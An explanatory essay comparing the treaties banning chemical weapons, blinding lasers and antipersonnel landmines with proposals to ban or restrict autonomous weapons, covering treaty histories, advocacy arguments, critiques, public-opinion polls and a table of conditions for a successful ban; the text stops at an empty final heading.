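# Do the bans on chemical weapons, blinding lasers and landmines show that autonomous weapons can be banned?

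## The three earlier bans and how they have held

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2013. Campaigners and many of those governments want a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it. They often point to the 1993 convention banning chemical weapons, the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers and the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Whether these bans show that states can also ban autonomous weapons depends on what they agreed to give up each time and whether they then gave it up.

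States have not agreed on an exact definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition above matches the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes international humanitarian law. This is the law of armed conflict, which includes the duties to spare civilians and to avoid unnecessary suffering. In the paper's account, a person switches the weapon on, and it then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. It does not need artificial intelligence to do this. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

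By this test, autonomous weapons are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that US warships have carried since 1980, can track an incoming missile and open fire without a sailor picking the target. Israel's Harpy, a "loitering" attack drone, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, without anyone having chosen that particular radar. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to the Geneva delegates, treats "fully autonomous weapons" as not yet existing. Its definition depends on the absence of meaningful human control, which is the degree of human judgement over the use of force that treaty supporters want the law to require. A crew that watches a Phalanx and can stop it arguably has that control. Drones are harder to classify. If a pilot picks out a tank and software only steers the drone over the last stretch, the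 ICRC does not count the drone as autonomous, although from the ground it may look like one that found the tank by itself.

Most treaty proposals therefore take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the use of the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a warship or a radar, but not a house that soldiers have moved into. The ICRC would also limit how long and over what area these weapons operate and how many times they strike, and would allow their use only where civilians are absent. A human would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off or, where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself. A Phalanx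 could meet these conditions, as could a Harpy in the right place, but a drone that targets soldiers would be prohibited. People who speak of a "ban" on autonomous weapons today usually mean a partial prohibition like this one.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980 with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and the parties can add protocols as new weapons appear. By long practice, the parties make decisions by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. They adopted the ban on blinding lasers under this rule, but the landmine ban had to be negotiated outside the convention.

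### Blinding lasers

The laser ban began with a failed proposal in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought they were science fiction. The ICRC, where Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, noticed articles in military journals suggesting that the weapons were real and convened four meetings of experts. At the first, in June 1989, the experts considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether they would blind people. In 1990 specialists in lasers and the eye studied the technical and medical questions. Opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so doctors and psychiatrists then compared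 blindness with other war injuries. In April 1991, 37 government officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. The participants disagreed on whether existing law forbade blinding, but the great majority recommended a new CCW protocol.

The parties to the CCW had called a review conference to tighten its rules on landmines, and Sweden pressed them to leave room for another protocol. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers. Only the United States opposed the idea outright, but under the consensus rule its opposition alone could have blocked the protocol. That spring, the Chinese company Norinco put a blinding laser on sale at an arms fair, while an American rifle-mounted laser was about to go into production. The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September. The conference adopted Protocol IV in Vienna on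 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The rule covers the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The protocol also forbids the parties to transfer such weapons to anyone. Three other articles require feasible precautions when armies use other lasers, exempt blindness that is a side effect of legitimate use, and define "permanent blindness" as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to being unable to see at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 200.

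Under the protocol, armies may still use lasers to measure range, mark targets for guided weapons, disable an enemy's sensors, dazzle people temporarily and burn objects. Cook (2026), in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*, reported in November that a Ukrainian laser had destroyed a Russian attack drone near critical infrastructure, a use the protocol does not restrict. The protocol also does not forbid states to make or store blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck writes that ten delegations wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification (a way for parties to check each other's compliance) and that there was no time to negotiate it. An Austrian article on consultation over compliance was also dropped, mostly for lack of time.

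Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that blinding lasers had never been used in armed conflict. It also wrote that no one had ever produced them, which is wrong. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that Norinco made 22 of its ZM-87 "laser disturbers" and apparently sold several abroad, and that the device could permanently damage eyes at a range of two to three miles. The sales leaflet had advertised injury to an enemy's eyes as a major application. Doswald-Beck saw signs by 1996 that Norinco had taken the laser off the market, though production seems to have continued until 2000. She writes that the only blinding laser anyone had deployed was one that the British navy mounted on ships in the early 1980s and later dropped. Protocol IV still counts as a pre-emptive ban, meaning one adopted before a weapon has been widely produced or used. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch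 believed that no country had begun full-scale production or fielded such lasers in significant numbers.

Two incidents may have involved a ZM-87. In April 1997, a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries during a helicopter flight to photograph a Russian merchant ship off Washington state. No one confirmed that there was a laser on board, and the protocol was not yet in force. In 2003, someone aimed a laser at two US Apache helicopters near the border between the Koreas. Stars and Stripes' *U.S. says Apache copters were targeted by laser weapons near Korean DMZ* reported that American intelligence officials suspected North Korea had acquired ZM-87s. This does not prove that a ZM-87 was used or that anyone was permanently blinded.

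China's later laser guns are a harder case for the treaty. The Chinese army's own newspaper wrote in December 2015 that the country had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons", in a translation by CCAS, an Indian think tank. A list of Chinese laser guns by RSIS (2018), a Singapore institute, includes two models with "blinding" in their names. Yet the makers describe the effect as temporary, and The National Interest gives a figure of ten to sixty seconds for those two models. The protocol's ban depends on what a weapon is specifically designed to do, but a laser's effect also depends on distance. Drollette (2014) points out that a beam bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently damage an eye at 50, and one American dazzler has a built-in radar that cuts the beam when somebody comes closer than 41 metres. Drollette concluded that the world was edging towards the weapons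 it had banned.

Lasers pointed at aircrews have since become a regular form of harassment. Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming one at its patrol aircraft over the Red Sea (Burke, *Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission*, July 2025). In November 2025 the British defence ministry complained that lasers from a Russian ship had hit Royal Air Force pilots (Pashby, *Can the UK counter Russian laser threats?*, 2025). More armies want "laser rifles", according to Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like*. None of this is a confirmed use of a weapon that Protocol IV forbids. The protocol has no inspectors, so the lack of a confirmed violation is weaker evidence than it would be under a treaty with inspections. But mass blinding would be hard to hide, and no army has practised it in any war since 1995. The protocol had 109 parties in 2018 (Montalvan, *China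 -outlaws of the sea*, 2023).

### Chemical weapons

Doswald-Beck called Protocol IV, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, the first prohibition of a weapon not yet used in battle since 1868, when a declaration signed in St Petersburg renounced small exploding bullets. The ICRC also cites these two bans as its examples of success. A pre-emptive ban agreed between those dates, at the Hague peace conference of 1899, failed. Governments had agreed to abstain from using projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, which no army then had in service. The United States refused to sign, and its delegate, the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no reason to think gas crueller than the weapons already in use.

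The declaration held until the first large war between its parties. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany could claim to have kept to the letter of the declaration, which covered only projectiles, but both sides went on to fire gas shells in enormous numbers. Gas is usually estimated to have killed around 90,000 people by 1918 and injured more than a million.

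The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of poison gas, however delivered, and of bacteriological weapons. States could still make and stockpile gas, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it, so the rule amounted to a promise not to use it first. Italy broke the rule in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq broke it on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s. In Europe during the Second World War, the main belligerents held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them as much as the law did.

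The Chemical Weapons Convention closed these gaps. Negotiators finished it in 1992, after more than a decade of talks in another Geneva forum that works by consensus. States began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of chemical weapons as well as their use, and requires states that have them to destroy them. An inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks compliance. The convention has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

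Eight states declared stockpiles totalling some 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Both countries missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW then confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only multilateral treaty that has removed an entire class of weapons, under inspection, from the declared arsenals of the largest military powers. The United States and the Soviet Union had earlier scrapped a whole class of missiles under inspection, but under a bilateral treaty of 1987.

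The word "declared" matters because a state can lie about what it holds. Syria joined the convention in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack outside Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons but kept some back. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and a chlorine attack at Douma in April 2018, among others, and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. In 2018 the OPCW also confirmed the identity of the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England; Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Since late 2024 the OPCW has found CS, a riot-control gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Most of these violations have been small compared with the chemical attacks of 1915 to 1918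 or the Iran–Iraq war, and no party openly claims a right to use chemical weapons. The convention has not ended their use, but it has made the weapons scarce and led those who use them to deny it.

### Landmines

A landmine goes off when a person or vehicle triggers it, with no human decision at that moment, so the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In that respect they are the closest of the three precedents. The CCW first restricted mines in a 1980 protocol that soon proved too weak. An attempt to strengthen it failed at the 1995 Vienna conference, which also produced Protocol IV. In May 1996 the parties agreed on an amended text that required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay live, but still allowed armies to use antipersonnel mines.

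Governments that wanted a ban then stopped waiting for the others. In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for like-minded states, the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by inviting states to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria supplied a draft. The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but did not get them and stayed out. In early December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

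The Ottawa treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, which can be extended, to clear their minefields. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles remain legal, and so do mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Parties report once a year on their own compliance, and the campaign's researchers publish separate reports.

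Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose to more than 6,000 in 2024 with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine. Parties have rarely used mines, though Yemen admitted that its forces had laid some in 2011. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, but the treaty seemed to influence at least one of them. In 2014 the American government pledged to follow its main requirements everywhere except on the Korean peninsula, a policy it dropped in 2020 and restored in 2022. But Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

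Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first parties to withdraw from the treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, and their departure reduced the membership from 166 to 161. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension. Formal withdrawal would not have helped Ukraine, because a party at war when it gives notice remains bound until the war is over. The ICRC attributes the survival of mines to military powers' reluctance to give them up before their potential adversaries do. The five departures fit that explanation, since each of these countries borders Russia or its ally Belarus, but Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in.

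### What a precedent might support

People may cite these treaties to argue that states can ban a weapon before anyone uses it. Protocol IV supports this claim, although a few blinding lasers already existed, but the 1899 gas declaration suggests that such a ban may fail its first serious test. The ICRC believes full compliance was possible with lasers and exploding bullets because nobody had fielded them. As the Phalanx and the Harpy show, it is too late to ban autonomous weapons as a whole before they are fielded, but it may not be too late for the kinds that the ICRC most wants to prohibit.

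Of the three treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence that states will give up, under inspection, a weapon they already hold. Protocol IV does not require states to destroy their blinding lasers, and parties to the Ottawa treaty destroyed their mines without an inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force nearly a century after the first declaration on gas, and destroying the declared stockpiles took another quarter of a century.

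The Ottawa treaty supports the claim that a ban can work without the largest powers. It led members to clear mined land and destroy their stockpiles, and for a time it changed the behaviour of at least one government that had refused to sign. But it also left some members exposed to Russia, which had never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five of its neighbours decided that staying in the treaty was too dangerous.

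## The case that the earlier bans can be repeated

Supporters of a treaty rely most on the laser ban, because it was pre-emptive. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made this argument in their November 2015 memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*. They found in the records of the 1995 conference and the ICRC's expert meetings that people had raised the same five concerns about lasers that others were now raising about autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, urged governments to "adopt the same solution" in the clinic's accompanying press release, *Ramp Up Action to Ban Killer Robots* (2015).

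### Five parallels with 1995

The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule of war applies. Some lawyers think a weapon that offends either standard is unlawful for that reason alone, while others use the standards only to interpret existing rules. In 1991 Doswald-Beck asked the ICRC's experts to take the clause into account when considering restrictions on lasers. At the 1995 conference, Human Rights Watch itself called blinding lasers "inhumane", and a UN agency called them "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity". The ICRC showed the public photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The memorandum argues that autonomous weapons offend the same standards in a different way, because a machine without compassion would determine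 when to take a life.

Some of this evidence dates from after the conference adopted the protocol. In May 1996, seven months after the adoption, the Chinese delegate praised the protocol because "for the first time in human history" governments had outlawed an inhumane weapon before anyone used it. A Chinese company had put such a laser on sale in 1995. The European Parliament called deliberate blinding contrary to the public conscience in a resolution dated June 1995 in the paper's text and December 1995 in a footnote. December seems more likely, because the paper also quotes the resolution as urging states to ratify the protocol, which did not exist until October. These statements show how governments and parliamentarians described the ban after its adoption, which is weaker evidence of why governments agreed to it.

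Danger to civilians is a better argument against autonomous weapons than it was against blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons are expected to struggle to tell civilians from fighters who hide among them, and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law requires. The main legal objection to lasers was the needless suffering of soldiers, although the ICRC warned that mass-produced lasers could blind large numbers of civilians too. Switzerland told the conference that "[n]obody had ever lost a war by remaining human". Several other governments spoke of protecting civilians, but the conference was mainly about landmines and Mexico's statement covered both weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of this concern was about lasers.

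The record is clearer on proliferation. The ICRC told delegates in 1995 that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle" and that manufacturers were about to export the weapons on a large scale. Experts at its earlier meetings had expected repressive governments, terrorists and criminals to acquire them. They also argued that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch and the clinic believe concern about proliferation helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

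They apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, which would need no expensive or rare materials. It will persuade a government only if that government expects a ban to keep the weapon from its enemies. Few companies made blinding lasers in 1995. If many groups can build autonomous weapons from ordinary parts, a ban is more urgent but also harder to enforce. They argue that an absolute ban would do more to stop the spread than looser rules, which some users would ignore.

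The governments that wanted a laser protocol disagreed about what existing law said. India thought that deliberate blinding was already illegal and wanted a protocol for that reason. Argentina wanted one because no treaty covered lasers. Sweden considered the weapons unlawful but wrote in 1994 that a general principle could not settle the legality of a particular weapon. Governments now disagree about autonomous weapons in a similar way, and one argument for a treaty is that it would settle the matter and put pressure even on countries that stayed out. The laser example is encouraging for supporters, but these governments all came to want new law, so it offers less guidance on persuading a government that considers existing law sufficient and wants no new law.

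The fifth concern was that a ban would hold back legitimate technology. Japan wanted to protect lasers for guidance and measurement, and the European Union did not want to limit legitimate military uses. Their fears proved groundless, as armies kept using lasers in these ways and surgeons now correct eyesight with them. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons would likewise allow self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. It would forbid research only on technology that had no use except in such weapons or was explicitly intended for them.

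The United States set a similar condition. It had already invested in blinding lasers, but in September 1995 it told the conference that it would join the emerging consensus if the protocol left other military lasers alone. According to a footnote in the memorandum, Human Rights Watch had published a list of ten American laser systems that could injure people, and the press had taken an interest. The defense secretary, William Perry, reportedly found few senior officers who thought blinding was a useful or proper method of warfare. So a major military power did give up a weapon on which it had spent money, as supporters of a ban want to show, though it was a weapon its own officers did not much want.

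Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) extended the argument to the bans on chemical weapons and landmines. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals only as weapons and leaves the chemical industry free to trade. One reason for banning chemical weapons was that users could not control them once the wind spread them, a concern the UN secretary-general's office had raised in a 1969 report. The Ottawa treaty's exemption for mines that a soldier detonates by remote control may be the most useful legal model for supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a mine causes much the same injuries as a banned one, but the law treats it differently because a human decides whether to detonate it.

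### The differences the authors admit

Human Rights Watch and the clinic acknowledged that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ in several ways. People objected to lasers because of the injury they cause, but they object to autonomous weapons because of who, or what, makes the decision. The main legal concern with lasers was unnecessary suffering, while for autonomous weapons it is the duty to spare civilians. Blinding lasers are also a particular type of weapon, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class. Human Rights Watch and the clinic thought this difference in breadth mattered less than the effect on warfare, which autonomous weapons might revolutionise and blinding lasers would not have changed very much.

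They think these differences make a ban more necessary, because an arms race in autonomous weapons could upset the balance of power and the weapons could cause far more widespread harm than blinding lasers. This is a reasonable argument that governments should ban the weapons, but it does not show that they will. Armies have more reason to keep a weapon that could revolutionise war than one that their officers regard as distasteful and not very useful. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof soon published a reply disputing the precedent.

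### What the campaign took from the landmine campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London in April 2013. Its coordinator, Human Rights Watch, had helped to start the landmine campaign in 1992. Veterans of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives) also joined, and by 2020 the coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

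The landmine campaigners divided the work. The ICRC and aid organisations gathered injury figures from field hospitals, others exhibited photographs of victims, and the campaign published lists of governments that supported or opposed a ban. Most armies had regarded mines as ordinary defensive weapons. The campaigners compared mines with weapons of mass destruction and pointed to studies that questioned their military value, until many governments found them embarrassing to defend. Human Rights Watch hopes for a similar stigma against autonomous weapons, which it thinks could influence armed groups and states outside the treaty. The American pledge of 2014 on landmines is some evidence that stigma can influence states outside a treaty.

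The landmine campaign also set a precedent for leaving the CCW if talks there failed. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each moved elsewhere after one failed attempt, but the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed in the CCW through two review cycles and ten years. The pandemic was one cause of the delay.

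Before the next review conference, in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Only about 30 states had backed a ban in 2020, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, since a binding instrument could restrict the weapons without banning them. The 98 states are also fewer than the number that signed the Ottawa treaty when it opened.

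### Rosert and Sauer's objection

Some of the most useful criticism of this template comes from people who want it to succeed. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the German armed forces' university in Munich, belongs to a committee of scholars and scientists that co-founded the campaign. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he described regulation as difficult but feasible. But he and Elvira Rosert of Hamburg University think the campaign borrowed too much from its predecessors.

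Rosert and Sauer's first complaint in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) is about the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. This argument worked against landmines, which will never be able to tell them apart, but Rosert and Sauer warned that better technology might remove the objection to autonomous weapons. The argument also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares everyone else, and it could lead governments to settle for restricting the weapons to places without civilians, such as the high seas. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. They argue that a machine that selects a person to kill treats that person as a data point, and that this is wrong however accurate the machine is and whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian.

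They answer the objection that dignity is a vague idea by pointing out that proportionality is vague too, and lawyers use it all the time. To the objection that a dead person is equally dead whether a human or a machine made the decision, they reply that the difference matters to the victim, and even more to the society doing the killing, which may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier has to bear the responsibility. They concede that dignity carries less weight in the CCW than in other UN bodies, but they expected the talks to move elsewhere.

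In a later comparison with the laser and landmine campaigns, Rosert and Sauer found further problems. Everyone can imagine being blind, and campaigners could make the case against mines with photographs of people who had lost their legs, but autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. They may also look the same as remotely operated weapons, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer also saw no government willing to lead as Canada had on mines. They advised campaigners to ask for a legal duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also suggested trying to introduce majority voting in the CCW, which the treaty does not rule out, before moving the talks elsewhere.

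The campaign has adopted much of this advice, whether or not it did so in response. In 2020 Human Rights Watch proposed a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It also proposed prohibiting weapons that select people using data such as weight, heat or sound, on the ground that these weapons violate human dignity. In 2024 the campaign warned of machines reducing people "to data points", as quoted in Lushenko (2025), *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, recommends adapting the older methods while preserving their principles.

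A duty of human control removes the need to list every forbidden machine, and the dignity argument still applies when sensors improve. But this reasoning differs somewhat from the argument from precedent, because the earlier campaigns won by showing what a weapon did to people's bodies. Neither the laser ban nor the landmine ban depended on persuading governments that a lawful, accurate killing could still be wrong.

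### The researchers' letters

In July 2015 more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. About 17,000 others endorsed it, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories predicted that the weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group. According to Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), the subject drew widespread media attention, particularly after the letter. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries sent a second letter to the parties to the CCW, asking them to prevent an arms race and protect civilians from misuse of the weapons.

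The 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers compares them with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them. It adds that most physicists supported the ban on blinding lasers. The comparison assumes that what most of a profession wants has some effect on what governments build. Chemists helped make the Chemical Weapons Convention work, and chemical companies accepted inspections of their plants. But Fritz Haber, a chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, organised the German gas attack at Ypres in 1915, and thousands of Soviet scientists worked on biological weapons after their government had signed the treaty banning them. A weapons programme needs only a small part of a profession. Scientists' support probably counts for more once governments are already negotiating, when it can reassure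 them that a ban will not damage research or industry.

A dispute in early 2026 tested the influence of one company. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set a deadline for wider access, with the contract at stake. Anthropic kept its conditions, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had also awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025. A company can withhold its own product, but the government can buy from its competitors unless they refuse too.

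### Does the public conscience object?

If the Martens Clause has any force, public opinion matters. Human Rights Watch treats both public opinion and morality as shaping the public conscience, and the campaign has commissioned several polls.

For the largest survey, the polling company Ipsos questioned 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that an average of 61% opposed using such weapons in war, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. India was the exception, with 56% in favour. Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* lists majorities against the weapons in Russia (58%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%). The samples in Russia, China, India and several other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the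 population, so the figures for those countries are less reliable than those for Europe or the United States. Opposition was also 61% in late 2018, across 26 countries, and 56% in January 2017, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019).

Of the people who opposed the weapons, 66% gave as a reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, and only 24% thought the weapons would be illegal. This supports Rosert and Sauer's advice to argue from dignity. But Ipsos asked how people felt about the weapons, not whether they wanted a treaty. In October 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country should work towards an international ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). Only 13% thought it should not, as Swissinfo's *Poll* reported, while support reached 72% in Switzerland and 81%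 in Ireland.

Researchers have disputed for a decade how firm this opposition is. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) found that most Americans were opposed, active-duty troops most of all. The political scientist Michael Horowitz repeated a version of the question but described different circumstances to different people. His *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) found that opposition was "contextual" and weakened when the weapons offered greater military benefits than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter replied in Duck of Minerva with *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), which rejected his approach as a test of conscience. Horowitz answered her in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) but called her survey "path-breaking".

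People may have a moral objection to autonomous weapons and still set it aside when an experimenter tells them that the weapons will work well, and governments will describe the weapons that way too. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected opinion similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

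Recent polls also show that people's answers depend on the question they are asked. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89). The question described a "defense system", which may have made it sound more acceptable. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were less likely to approve of this system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted answers about four times as strongly.

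Americans gave a firmer answer when pollsters asked about human control. In February 2026 the polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults for ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It also reports that 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured research without deployment. In a March poll of 2,200 adults for ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, 66% said the armed forces should have safeguards against fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. That question also mentioned mass surveillance, so some people may have been responding mainly to the surveillance part.

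In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing AI-enabled weapons, a broader category than autonomous ones. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% opposed developing them and 39% were in favour, but support rose to 53% if another country was developing them. Those who changed their minds might welcome a treaty that also bound their country's rivals. When YouGov asked about a ban, it did not specify whether Russia or China would join.

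## The case that autonomous weapons are too different

Rebecca Crootof answered the memorandum on blinding lasers the same month, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). She agreed that autonomous weapons needed new law. She worried that hackers could misuse them, that nobody might be answerable for what they did, and that they would make it politically easier to go to war. But she thought the laser ban had worked because of specific features of blinding lasers, and that autonomous weapons shared few of them.

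### Twelve conditions for a ban

Crootof identified eight characteristics that successful past bans shared. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve officer, compared weapons by their effectiveness, novelty, deployment, disruptiveness and notoriety, and by whether military doctors could already treat the wounds. Crootof merged the two lists into twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that only one, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

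The table's entries for lasers and autonomous weapons follow Crootof's judgements where she gives them. The other entries are based on each weapon's record when it was banned. "No" means the condition does not help the case for a ban, either because it counts against one or because it does not apply.

| Condition that helps a ban | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Chemical weapons | Autonomous weapons |
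|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Other means can do a similar job | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| It resembles known weapons, with familiar effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier rules cover it or similar weapons | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is unlikely to disrupt society or the military balance | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | Yes | No | No | No |
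| It causes needless injury | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is notorious enough to rouse campaigners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States are sufficiently committed | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Outsiders can identify violations | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Blinding lasers and chemical weapons each meet eight conditions outright, landmines seven and autonomous weapons one. Landmines are a difficult case for Crootof's argument because most states agreed to ban them even though armies found them useful and most had stocks of them. The United States and the Soviet Union had also held chemical weapons for decades. So the conditions help a ban succeed, but a ban can succeed without several of them. This is consistent with Crootof's argument, since she writes only that a ban is "more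 likely" to succeed where they hold.

But neither exception shows a major power giving up a weapon that it considered both highly effective and hard to replace. The powers that most valued landmines stayed out of the treaty, and five members that came to value them again have left. The United States and Russia destroyed their declared chemical weapons, but gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits.

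Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, later applied his own criteria to the question and found that some characteristics of the weapons favoured regulation and others did not. He thought states were unlikely to agree on specific rules in the immediate future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be, whereas Crootof already called them "uniquely effective". If Watts was right, experience in war could make governments more willing, or much less willing, to give the weapons up.

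### What a narrower treaty would change

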